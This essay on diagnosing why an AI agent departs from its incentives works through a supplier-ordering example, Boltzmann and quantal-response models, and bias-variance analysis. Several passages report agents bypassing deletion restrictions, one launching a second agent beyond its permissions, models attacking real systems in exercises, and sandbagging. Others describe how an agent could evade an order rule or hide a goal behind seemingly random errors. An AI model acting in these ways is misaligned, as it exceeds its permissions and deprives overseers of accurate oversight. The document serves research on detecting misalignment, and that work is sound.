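# Telling an AI agent's goals apart from noise, limited ability and limited effort when it departs from its incentives

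## Incentive-optimal behavior and the competing explanations for departures from it

Incentive-optimal behavior is what an agent would do if it cared only about its score and made no errors. Economists predict what people and firms will do by working out which action earns the most reward. The same reasoning applies to AI agents that work for an organization. Real agents often do something else, and the reason is rarely obvious to an observer. The agent may have a goal of its own, which worries safety researchers most. It may also have lacked the ability to do better, misunderstood what the organization wanted, or done worse by chance.

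### Agents, scores and predictions

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a system trained to continue text. The model reads a description of its situation and writes out an action, such as a click, a search or a payment. The surrounding software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, repeating this loop until the task is done. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a very simple shopping agent. Their program opens a mock online store with eight products, sends the model a screenshot and a request to buy something suitable for a typical person, and records what the model puts in the cart.

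A score is any number that the organization uses to judge the agent's work, such as money saved or support tickets closed. The organization may state it in the agent's instructions, or the developer may have used it as the reward in training. (If the organization only keeps a private tally, the score never reaches the agent and so isn't an incentive at all.) Once the score is known, the prediction is mechanical. If $S(a)$ is the score that action $a$ would bring, the incentive-optimal action is

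$$a^* = \arg\max_a S(a),$$

the action with the highest score among those open to the agent. Where outcomes are uncertain, the expected score takes the place of the score.

A deviation, or residual, is the difference between what the agent did and what a stated model of the agent predicted. The model has to be stated because the same action can be a large deviation from one model and no deviation from another.

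Allouah and colleagues ran price tests in which all the listings were identical except that one was cheaper, so there was only one sensible choice. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, still failed to choose it about 9% of the time when the price gap was small. With a 1% discount, the older GPT-4o failed in more than 25% of trials and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in more than 63%; a 10% discount reduced failures markedly. These models are now well behind the frontier, and the researchers had not told them to minimize price, so the rates are weak evidence about how a current agent with an explicit score would behave. The results do show that an agent can depart from the obvious choice even when no other product offers any advantage.

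### A purchasing agent and its 300 odd orders

Consider a company that lets an agent place its orders and scores it on savings, in thousands of dollars. Three suppliers make the same offers every time: A saves 10, B saves 9 and C saves 6. An agent that cared only about the score would pick A on every order. Over 1,000 orders, the record looks like this:

| Supplier | Saving per order | Predicted orders | Actual orders | Deviation | Savings lost |
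|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 600 | −400 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 100 | +100 | 100 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 300 | +300 | 1,200 |

The company saved $8.7 million of a possible $10 million, and the orders for C account for $1.2 million of the $1.3 million gap.

The odd thing about this record is that C beat B. Confusing a saving of 10 with a saving of 9 is an easy slip, and confusing 10 with 6 is a harder one, so an agent that was merely careless about savings should have sent most of its stray orders to B. (The Boltzmann model of noisy choice makes this intuition exact.) The tilt toward the worst offer looks like a preference. But at least six explanations fit the count:

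- The agent has a goal that C serves, perhaps a leaning toward that brand left over from training, and gives up savings to pursue it.
- The agent cannot compare the prices reliably, say because C quotes by the crate and the others by the unit, so C sometimes looks cheapest.
- The model chooses its words by a weighted random draw, and some of the draws land on C.
- C occupies a place in the list that the model favors, whichever supplier is there.
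- The agent took an instruction such as "keep a backup supplier active" as an order to send C regular business.
- The agent accepts the first offer that clears some bar, for instance a saving of 5, and on those orders it came to C first.

The word "goal" can misleadingly suggest human wants when applied to a language model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research), defines motivations more modestly, as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behavior across many contexts. Under that definition, saying that the agent has a goal that C serves means that one short description will predict its choices in situations nobody has tried yet, which is a stronger claim than saying that it picked C 300 times.

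The claim that a preference explains the deviation can also be made to fit after the fact. Anyone can add a term for "likes C" to the model of the agent, set its size to match the 300 orders, and report that no deviation remains. The term would fit just as well if the real cause were the page layout.

Random sampling explains why the agent's choices vary, but not why it chooses C three times as often as B.

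The more mundane explanations are all plausible. Allouah and colleagues shuffled products around the page and found that all three models in their main experiments favored the top row, while GPT-4.1 strongly favored the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. This position bias could look like loyalty to a supplier whose product was in a favored slot, and that loyalty could seem to disappear when the model was changed. A model can also misread what it is shown. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a math test in which DeepSeek R1 could see documentation about what would happen to its deployment if it scored too well. The model underperformed, and inspection showed that it had often taken the documentation as an instruction to do so, although the result looked like strategic self-interest.

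The post lists ten such cases, all alarming at first sight, and concludes that closer study of concerning behavior has mostly found benign causes. The cases were picked to make that point, so they give no usable estimate of how often concerning behavior is benign. They do show that benign explanations should be tested before anyone concludes that the agent had bad intentions.

### Why the cause matters

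Developers need to know why a model departed from its incentives because the right response depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused (it might have been trying to make the system faster), a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a command the filter does not recognize, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection.

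The purchasing company faces the same choice. It could add a rule that holds any order for C while A is cheaper. If the agent misreads crate prices, the rule catches the error and nobody has to understand it further. But an agent trying to send business to C could evade the rule by splitting the order into amounts too small to trigger it, or by entering a false price for A.

Users have reported similar behavior outside the laboratory. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that showed scheming or related behavior. In one, an agent recognized that a restriction stopped it from deleting files and found another way to delete them. In another, a Gemini agent confined to planning reportedly launched a second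 agent that had permission to write code. The reports are mostly screenshots, and some may be wrong. If they are right, neither agent needed a secret agenda to act this way, because an agent that is simply determined to finish its task will also look for a way around an obstacle. So the choice of safeguard depends on whether the agent will keep looking for another route when the first one closes, which is a slightly narrower question than whether it has bad goals.

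A company can also make the opposite mistake and treat a misread instruction as sabotage. It may then replace a useful agent, or pay people to check every order, when one clear sentence in the instructions would have fixed the problem.

### Mistake and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines two terms that much of this discussion relies on, "mistake" and "misalignment". A mistake is harm that the system did not realize it was causing. The paper's example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, not knowing that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment is harm that the system causes knowingly, against its developer's intent, as when a model gives answers that it knows are false but that stand up to human scrutiny. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*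 adopts the distinction but replaces the developer's intent with the user's, which suits the purchasing agent better.

Mistakes and misalignment call for different defenses. Shah and colleagues address mistakes with ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, gradual rollout and automatic checks on each action. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider.

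Both terms refer to what people intended, whereas a deviation is measured against a score, which may not match what they intended. A purchasing agent that forged A's invoices to show bigger savings could match the incentive-only prediction and still be misaligned. One that avoided A because A's parts were unsafe would deviate on every order, though the company might approve.

The line between mistake and misalignment is unclear partly because it depends on what "knowingly" means. Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly, to include a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias and even one whose training led it to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good. Shaffer Shane and colleagues met the same difficulty when studying incidents. They call the boundary between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred", and they concede that limited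 ability may better explain several of the most damaging incidents they found, including one in which a coding agent asked to clear a cache wiped a user's entire drive. They expect this explanation to become less plausible as models improve, since a more capable model is less likely to have misunderstood.

Further investigation can substantially change a diagnosis. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its models had attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and so as mistakes, because Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. In September, after a longer investigation, it reclassified them as two kinds of misalignment: recklessness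 and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

Part of the evidence came from Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. When investigators showed separate copies of the model the same outputs without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Stronger hints that the system was real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It is hard to say how far the model understood that it was causing harm. Anthropic also found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task, so "misaligned" here does not mean that the model had a hidden aim.

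In another incident, the same model came closer to acting "knowingly" in the ordinary sense. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model continued an attack after learning that its target was a real person who was not involved in the exercise, and that it often acknowledged the risk of harm as it did so. Even then, the model frequently reinterpreted real targets as simulated ones in its reasoning.

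### Each explanation predicts a pattern

All six explanations can account for the tally of 600, 100 and 300, so the tally cannot be used to choose between them. They can be tested because their predictions differ about what would happen if something changed.

| Explanation | What the orders for C should do |
|---|---|
| A goal that C serves | Stay with C when the list order, wording and price format change; drop when C stops serving the goal |
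| Inability to compare prices | Drop when all prices are in the same unit, or when C's disadvantage grows |
| Random sampling | Fall on different orders when the company reruns the same batch |
| C's place in the list | Move to whichever supplier takes that place |
| A misread instruction | Disappear once the instruction is clear |
| Stopping at the first acceptable offer | Occur only where the agent reaches C before A and B |

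Some of these patterns overlap, so one test is seldom enough. Moving C from the top of the list to the bottom would reduce its orders whether the agent favors the top slot or stops at the first acceptable offer. Lowering C's saving from 6 to 2 while keeping it at the top helps to tell these explanations apart. An agent that accepts only savings of at least 5 would now skip C, while one that simply favors the top slot would still tend to choose it. Causes can also combine, with a misread instruction explaining some of the 300 orders and the page layout explaining the rest.

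Telling a goal apart from a lack of ability takes two kinds of evidence. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, with alignment evaluations, which have to determine whether it will misbehave. For the purchasing agent, that means checking whether it can identify the cheapest offer when asked directly, and then whether it buys that offer when left alone.

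Nobody can check the true explanation afterwards, so *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on investigating this kind of behavior, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of proof. A capable agent that wanted to hide its goal could also imitate the patterns expected from noise, limited ability or limited effort. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that a competent misaligned model will act where it has plausible deniability. For example, an agent that favored C could buy from C only on orders with confusing price formats, and its record would then look like that of an agent that cannot do the arithmetic.

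## The Boltzmann model of noisy choice

The Boltzmann model puts numbers on the intuition that a merely careless agent should make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. It keeps the assumption that the agent cares only about its score and drops the assumption that it never errs. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u(b)}},$$

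where $u(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ and the sum runs over every action open to the agent. The constant β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent picks uniformly at random, and as β grows its choices approach perfect optimization. Machine-learning researchers know the formula as the softmax. Economists call it the logit model and usually write λ for β. According to Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, it is the most popular model of random choice among researchers who infer goals from behavior.

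### Two derivations

Psychologists needed a theory of noisy choice before economists did. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) trace the theory to work on perception such as Duncan Luce's in 1959. A person comparing two lights rarely errs when one is much brighter, but comes close to guessing when they are almost equally bright. We can model this by supposing that the person perceives each light's true brightness plus a random shock, and names whichever looks brighter.

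Applied to the purchasing agent, this means that the agent perceives a saving of $u(a) + \varepsilon(a)/\beta$ from each supplier and picks the largest. The softmax follows exactly if the shocks are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. For supplier $a$ to win with a shock of $x$, every rival $b$ must draw a shock below $x + \beta(u(a) - u(b))$. Multiplying those chances together and averaging over $x$ gives

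$$P(a) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x} \exp\Big(-e^{-x} \sum_b e^{-\beta(u(a)-u(b))}\Big)\, dx = \frac{1}{\sum_b e^{-\beta(u(a)-u(b))}},$$

and multiplying top and bottom by $e^{\beta u(a)}$ turns this into the softmax. The economist Daniel McFadden helped make models of this kind standard for analyzing what individuals choose. On this reading β measures how accurately the agent perceives payoffs. The shocks have a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so at β = 1 the agent typically misjudges a saving by something like $1,280. The misjudgments could come from a poor reading of the price list, or from computation that the agent cut short.

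The other derivation needs no story about perception. Suppose an observer knows only the agent's average payoff, $m$. Many sets of choice probabilities would produce that average, and the maximum-entropy principle selects the most random of them: the set that maximizes $-\sum_a P(a)\ln P(a)$ while keeping $\sum_a P(a)u(a) = m$ and making the probabilities sum to one. With a multiplier β on the payoff constraint and μ on the other, the condition for a maximum is

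$$-\ln P(a) - 1 + \beta u(a) - \mu = 0,$$

so $P(a)$ is again proportional to $e^{\beta u(a)}$. This makes the formula a sensible default for an agent whose workings nobody understands. It also means that a good fit is weak evidence that the agent compares payoffs internally, since the derivation assumed nothing of the sort.

### Which errors the model allows

Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum and leaves the odds between two actions:

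$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\beta(u(a)-u(b))}.$$

For any positive β, the agent chooses the better of two actions more often, and the odds of choosing the worse one fall exponentially as the difference in value grows. At β = 1, with savings measured in thousands of dollars, the agent picks B about 0.37 times as often as A, because B saves $1,000 less. It picks C about 0.018 times as often as A, because C saves $4,000 less. Over 1,000 orders, the model predicts about 721 choices of A, 265 of B and 13 of C.

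In the older "trembling hand" model, a player means to take the best action but slips with some fixed probability, however large the resulting loss. Goeree and colleagues recount that game theorists such as Reinhard Selten used these slips to ask which equilibria would survive small mistakes by an opponent. If the purchasing agent slipped on 40% of its orders and then chose B or C with equal chance, its orders would split 600, 200 and 200 among A, B and C. Cutting C's saving from 6 to 2 would not change those numbers, whereas under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, C's orders would fall from 13 to less than one. The shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested behaved more like the Boltzmann model in this respect, since they missed the cheaper product far less often when the discount was larger.

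The odds between two suppliers also don't depend on the other options, a property that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that this causes problems when two options are copies of each other. Suppose that the software lists A's offer twice. The agent's real decision hasn't changed, so A should still receive 721 orders. But the formula gives each copy the full weight of the original, which raises A's total to 838 and cuts B's from 265 to 154. The formula goes wrong because it assumes independent shocks, but an agent that misreads A's price in one listing will probably misread it in the copy too.

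### Fitting the supplier record

The value β = 1 was only an illustration. The best-fitting β is the one that makes the actual counts most probable, and for 600, 100 and 300 it is about 0.137. The model then predicts 408, 356 and 236, which give an average saving of 8.7 per order, the same as in the record. (Maximum likelihood always matches the average payoff in this model, so these are also the maximum-entropy probabilities for an agent that saves 8.7.)

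The model fits very badly. The chi-square statistic, which adds up (actual − predicted)²/predicted across the suppliers, is about 292. Three counts that must total 1,000 leave two free numbers, and fitting β uses one, so the test has one degree of freedom. If the model were correct, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. No positive β would make the model fit well, because B saves more than C and the model therefore always predicts more choices of B than of C.

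| Model | A | B | C | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual orders | 600 | 100 | 300 | |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 721 | 265 | 13 | about 6,350 |
| Boltzmann, β ≈ 0.137 | 408 | 356 | 236 | about 292 |
| Trembling hand, 40% slips | 600 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Boltzmann, β ≈ 1.79, bonus of 3.6 for C | 600 | 100 | 300 | 0 |

The trembling hand does better than the best Boltzmann fit, though it fails too, since it splits the errors evenly.

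The fitted β of 0.137 is also misleading, because it suggests an agent that can barely tell the suppliers apart. The agent chose A six times as often as B for a difference of only 1, which implies β = ln 6 ≈ 1.79. At that β, C should have received fewer than one order in 1,000. The orders for C bring the estimate close to zero because the model can fit them only by lowering β. An investigator who reported only the fitted β would therefore mistake an unexplained tendency to choose C for general incompetence.

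Adding a bonus $w$ to C's payoff lets the model represent that pull. The ratio of A's orders to B's still fixes β at 1.79. The ratio of A's orders to C's requires $\beta(10 - 6 - w) = \ln 2$, which gives $w \approx 3.6$. The model now reproduces the counts exactly, because it has two adjustable numbers for two free counts. It could do the same for any record in which A got more orders than B and every supplier got some orders. Even with the bonus, C is worth only about 9.6 to the agent, compared with 10 for A, so an agent with the same preference and no noise would never buy from C. In this model, the 300 orders therefore require both a preference and errors.

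The fit does not determine what the bonus is. If the software lists C in the same place every time, a pull of $\beta w \approx 6.47$ toward that place also fits the counts perfectly. So would 648 identical listings of C with no bonus, which is a good reason to check how many offers the agent saw. Moving B into C's place in the list would distinguish a preference for C, which would leave the counts at 600, 100 and 300, from a position effect of this size, which would send about 991 of the 1,000 orders to B.

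### When other players err too

So far the payoffs have stayed put whatever anyone else did. In an auction or a negotiation, the value of an action depends on the other players, who also make mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended noisy choice to this setting. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities follow from the expected payoffs of its actions, and those expected payoffs follow from the probabilities with which the other players actually choose. In the logit version, player $i$ takes action $j$ with probability

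$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\lambda \bar{u}_{ij}(p)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda \bar{u}_{ik}(p)}},$$

where $\bar{u}_{ij}(p)$ is the expected payoff of the action when everyone plays according to $p$. Since $p$ appears on both sides, finding the equilibrium means finding probabilities that reproduce themselves. As the errors vanish, the solution approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing its own.

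Players in this model respond to each other's noise, so small errors can have large effects. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount of money, both receive the lower of the two claims, and the player who claimed less also collects a small amount from the other. Each has a reason to undercut the other, and in the Nash equilibrium both make the lowest claim allowed. Goeree and colleagues note that in some versions of the game the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability at the high end of the allowed claims. Such players would deviate greatly from the Nash prediction even though both wanted only money.

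### Noise flexible enough to fit anything

The success of this approach in laboratory games raised the question of how much that success shows. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (published in the *American Economic Review* in 2008), Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed that the general theory rules out nothing in a single game. For any payoffs, and any choice probabilities that give every action some chance, some distribution of shocks reproduces the behavior perfectly. This holds even if the shocks average zero and are independent across actions, and it also holds for a single decision-maker.

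The supplier record shows how easily this happens. Suppose the agent perceives A's saving correctly but overestimates C's by 5 on 30% of orders and underestimates it by about 2.14 on the rest. Independently, it overestimates B's saving by 1.5 on one order in seven and underestimates it by 0.25 otherwise. Both errors average zero. C looks best on the 300 orders where its saving appears to be 11. B looks best on one in seven of the remaining 700, or 100 orders, and A looks best on the other 600. These counts match the record exactly, even though the agent has no preference for C.

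An agent that struggles with prices quoted by the crate would make exactly this sort of error, larger for C than for B. A model that lets the noise take any shape therefore cannot distinguish a goal from a lack of ability. The investigator has to restrict the noise, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that restriction.

One possible restriction is exchangeability, which means that swapping the shocks among the actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent Gumbel shocks are exchangeable, as are many others. Goeree and colleagues showed that exchangeable shocks always make better actions more likely to be chosen. C's large lead over B therefore rules out all exchangeable shocks, whatever the shape of the curve. Either the shocks are distributed differently for C than for B, or something besides savings affects the choice.

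Another assumption is invariance, which means the shocks keep the same distribution when the payoffs change. This gives predictions across situations even if the noise is lopsided. If C's saving rises and nothing else changes, C's share of orders cannot fall. Haile and colleagues extended the idea to several payoffs changing at once. If the actions are ranked by how much their payoffs rose, the combined share of the top few cannot fall. A related test removes options. If B goes out of stock and the noise affecting A and C stays the same, neither can lose orders.

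Invariance would separate the two perfect fits to the supplier record. Suppose that C's saving drops from 6 to 4.9. Under the misreading just described, C would lose all its orders, because even an overestimate of 5 would leave it at 9.9, just short of A. Under the bonus, C would still get about 56 in 1,000. (A smoother pattern of misreading would give a less tidy contrast.)

Goeree and colleagues instead restricted the choice probabilities directly. In their "regular" version, every action has some chance of being chosen, probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, raising an action's payoff makes it more likely, and better actions are more likely than worse ones.

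Real errors may break any of these rules. For example, an agent might take more care when the stakes are high, which violates invariance. Haile and colleagues report that experimenters typically estimate a new λ for each version of a game, which improves the fit but removes the predictions that could have tested the model.

### Why sampling temperature is not β

Language models have a randomness setting, called temperature, with a very similar formula, but β can't be read directly from it. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score $z$, and the software samples a token with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. Low temperatures concentrate the choice on the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the software always takes the top one.

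Temperature divides token scores, while β multiplies payoffs. β would equal $k/T$ if the agent answered with a single token naming a supplier and the token scores rose in proportion to savings, so that $z(a) = k\,u(a) + \text{constant}$. But the score for "C" may also depend on C's place in the list, its label, or how often the brand appeared in training text. If "C" happens to have the top score, an agent with its temperature set to zero buys from C every time, which makes its choices more consistent but no better. And if the agent reasons before it answers, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, so the decision may be nearly settled by the time the model writes the supplier's name.

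Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, varied both the temperature and the size of the payoffs. Six language models played a game in which one player earns more when their choices match and the other earns more when they differ. For the three models that ran on local hardware, Foster set temperatures between 0.25 and 2. Higher temperatures made the choices less predictable and pushed them toward an even split. Foster also multiplied all the prizes by ten, and then by ten again. For an agent with a fixed β per dollar, each increase should have had the same effect as multiplying β by ten, making any weak preference between the actions much stronger. No model's average share moved by more than 4.4 percentage points. In one version of the game, Google's Gemma 4 chose a particular action in 20.8%, 39.8% and 24.8% of its immediate answers as the base prize went from $10 to $100 to $1,000,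 with no consistent trend. The prizes were hypothetical and the prompt never told the models to maximize their earnings, so an agent with an explicit score might respond more. Still, it seems clear that raising the payoffs in this game did not have the same effect as lowering the temperature.

Raising the temperature doesn't always add randomness either. Foster also asked models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, at every temperature analyzed.

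In some tasks the two quantities do move together. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) asked a model which of two boxes a colored ball had come from, and fitted λ to the answers. The estimate was close to infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. The paper takes this as support for quantal response theory. But if λ were a constant divided by temperature, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 should have doubled λ to about 17.9. Temperature may resemble β here because the task depends on a single quantity, the evidence from the ball. In a purchasing decision, more factors can affect the token scores.

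### Fits to language-model choices

Any fitted β depends on the units of the payoffs. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites estimates of 4 to 16 for people when payoffs run from 0 to 1. For choices worth about half a cent, that range becomes 800 to 3,200 per dollar. The purchasing agent's β values of 1.79 and 0.137 both come from the same 1,000 orders. Rescaling the supplier savings so that C is 0 and A is 1 turns the first into about 7.2, which is within the range estimated for people, and the second into about 0.55, which is well below it.

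The most instructive attempt so far may be *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), which had to be corrected. It had language models play a bluffing game in which each player received a private number from 1 to 6, claimed to hold that number or a higher one, and decided which of the opponent's claims to challenge. In the corrected version, λ ranges from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. That would make the older and generally weaker model the more rational one, which is hard to believe. All the games ran at temperature 1, so the estimates also mix the models' preferences with the effects of sampling.

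The first version of the paper also reported a λ for Kimi K2. But a limit on reply length had left 1,274 of that model's 1,280 replies in the bluffing game empty, and the software had silently filled in a default move, so the λ described the default. A company studying its purchasing agent would have the same problem if its ordering system sent failed requests to C.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun then tested λ on choices they had held back from the fitting. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted these choices at least as well as every equilibrium and quantal response model they tried. They now treat λ as a summary of how one model played one game, not as a measure of rationality. That seems right, because a fitted λ is not evidence that an agent responds to payoffs if it predicts the agent's choices no better than a plain average does.

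Pooling data can also make consistent behavior look noisy. In one version of Foster's game, the matching player's two actions are equally good, so under the Boltzmann model it would choose each with equal probability on every run. When Gemma 4 reasoned before answering, it chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Each action was chosen half the time only because Foster had alternated their order. An investigator who saw only the totals would think the agent was choosing at random, although the order of the list predicted every choice.

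Fitting the model to games is also difficult because an action's expected payoff depends on what the agent believes about its opponent. If the model assumes the wrong belief, a sensible response to a mistaken expectation will look like noise. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) fits several models that make different assumptions about this belief. In one, the agent's belief is fixed. In another, both players' noisy responses must be mutually consistent, as in quantal response equilibrium. A third, quantal level-k, starts with a player who expects a random opponent, and each player after that expects an opponent one step less sophisticated than itself.

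### When the errors are systematic

Many real errors point the same way every time, and an observer who treats them as random Boltzmann noise can infer the wrong goal. Chan and colleagues measured this effect by simulation. They built artificial decision-makers with known goals and known flaws, such as optimism or short-sightedness, and tried to infer the goals from the behavior. When they assumed Boltzmann noise but the real flaw was something else, the result could be worse than if they had ignored the behavior and kept their initial guess.

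One of their examples is a small grid with a reward near the bottom and another at the top. A decision-maker that plans no more than four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and walks to it. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise thinks it considered both, and concludes that it values the bottom reward nearly as much as the top one, or more. The same mistake could happen with purchasing. If A and B paid half their savings as year-end rebates, an agent that looked only at the invoice would see savings of 5 and 4.5 against C's 6. It would buy from C to save money, but an observer using the bonus model would infer a preference for C.

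An imperfect account of the flaw can still help the observer. In many of the simulations, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Modeling short-sightedness as a steep discount on later rewards also worked better than assuming Boltzmann noise, although the decision-maker actually had a fixed planning limit. Chan and colleagues were surprised to find that a flawed decision-maker can reveal more about its goals than a perfect one, provided that the observer models the flaw correctly. For example, if the agent made no errors, it would always choose A, and nobody could detect the bonus of 3.6 for C from its orders.

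Standard Boltzmann models have another blind spot, which is that they cannot learn from repetition. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who has taken a longer route to work four days in a row. If the observer already knows the commuter's goal and β, the model treats the four days as four independent slips and confidently predicts the shortest route on the fifth. Their alternative applies the formula to whole policies, meaning complete rules for what to do in each situation:

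$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect. Good policies start out more likely than bad ones. Each observed action then shifts probability toward the policies that would have produced it, so after four days on the longer route the model expects a fifth.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Their model predicted the players' actions far more accurately than standard Boltzmann noise. It was nearly as accurate as a model trained by imitation on much more human data, even though it adapted to each player within an episode of under three minutes. It assumes that people are usually near-optimal, so it should predict poorly when an agent is very bad at its task.

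For the purchasing agent, a model of this kind would capture the run of orders for C and predict more of them, which is better than waiting for the errors to average out. But it would make the same prediction whether the agent preferred C, favored C's place in the list or kept misreading the crate prices.

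## Systematic and random error in repeated runs

Errors average out only when they fall on both sides of the right answer. An investigator can check whether an agent's errors do this by giving it the same task many times from the same starting point and comparing the answers. The part of the error that keeps the same direction across runs is systematic error, or bias, and the part that changes is random error, or variance. A goal of the agent's own should push its behavior in a steady direction, but bias can also occur without such a goal, and variance is not always the result of a slip.

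### Splitting the error in two

Suppose the right answer to a task is $t$, and the agent's answer $x$ varies from run to run around an average of $m$. The miss on any one run is $x - t = (m - t) + (x - m)$. Squaring this and averaging over runs gives

$$E[(x-t)^2] = (m-t)^2 + 2(m-t)\,E[x-m] + E[(x-m)^2].$$

The answers average $m$, so $E[x-m]$ is zero and the middle term disappears. That leaves

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

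Say the purchasing company also has an agent decide how many crates of a part to order each week, and the right number is always 10. A steady agent orders 8 every week, so its bias is −2 and its variance is zero. An erratic agent orders 8 or 12 equally often. Its orders average 10, so it has no bias, but each order is 2 away from that average, so its variance is 4. Both agents have a squared error of 4, so a company that looked only at this number would rate them equal.

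After 100 weeks the steady agent is 200 crates short. The erratic agent's large and small orders mostly cancel. Variances of independent errors add up, so its total has a variance of 400 and is typically off by about 20. Over $n$ decisions with bias $b$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error of the total is

$$n^2b^2 + n\sigma^2,$$

so the bias contributes $n|b|$ to the total miss while the noise contributes only about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$.

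An organization that makes many similar decisions should worry about biases too small to notice in any one of them, because bias accumulates faster than noise. If an agent has a bias of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2, bias makes up about 1% of its expected squared error on a single decision. After 100 decisions, bias contributes 20 to the total error, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. After 10,000, the figures are 2,000 and 200. The two are equal after $n = \sigma^2/b^2$ decisions, where $b$ is the bias and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation for a single decision.

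Errors in savings on supplier orders don't cancel in the same way, because no order can save more than supplier A's 10. An order for C loses 4, and no later order can make up for it. In the record of 600, 100 and 300 orders, the average saving is 8.7, so the bias is −1.3. The squared bias is 1.69 and the variance is 3.21, so variance makes up about 66% of the average squared error per order. Yet over 1,000 orders the bias costs $1.3 million, while random variation would typically change that total by only about $57,000. Even an agent that picked suppliers completely at random would have a systematic loss of about $1.7 million.

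The record also doesn't show whether the choices were random, because the agent handled each of the 1,000 orders only once. The company could rerun every order 30 times. Each order might go to A about 18 times, to B about 3 times and to C about 9 times. Or 600 of the orders might go to A every time, 100 to B every time and 300 to C every time, in which case there is no variance between runs and something about those 300 orders leads the agent to choose C. The original tally would be the same either way, but the remedy would differ. Taking the most common choice from 31 runs of each order would select A about 96% of the time in the first case, but would change nothing in the second.

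### Random errors that do not cancel

Errors cancel only if the company can offset one with another. If an order of 12 crates overflows the cold store and spoils the stock, ordering 8 the next week doesn't bring it back, and the company would be better off with the steady agent. Long tasks have the same problem, because each step builds on the last. An agent with a 1% chance per step of doing something irreversible has a 63% chance of doing it at least once in 100 steps. The coding agent that wiped a user's drive while clearing a cache may have handled every previous request correctly, but those successes didn't undo the damage.

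Rare large losses break the rule in a different way. Suppose an agent orders exactly 10 crates in 999 weeks out of 1,000 and 73 crates in the remaining one. Its squared error is also about 4, nearly all of it variance, and the standard deviation of its total over 100 weeks is again about 20. But no actual run of 100 weeks is off by about 20. In about 90% of runs the agent makes no error, so someone who reviewed 100 orders would probably conclude that it was perfect. In most of the other runs, the total is off by 63.

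*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to address this by fitting extreme-value distributions, which describe how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample does. The method uses an evaluation set to forecast how close a model will come to an unwanted behavior over a longer deployment. The forecasts depend on the evaluation queries resembling those in deployment. The alternative is to search for inputs that trigger the behavior, but a search can find cases too rare to occur in practice, and it can miss real ones by searching among the wrong inputs.

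The square-root rule also assumes that the errors are independent. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total becomes

$$n\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

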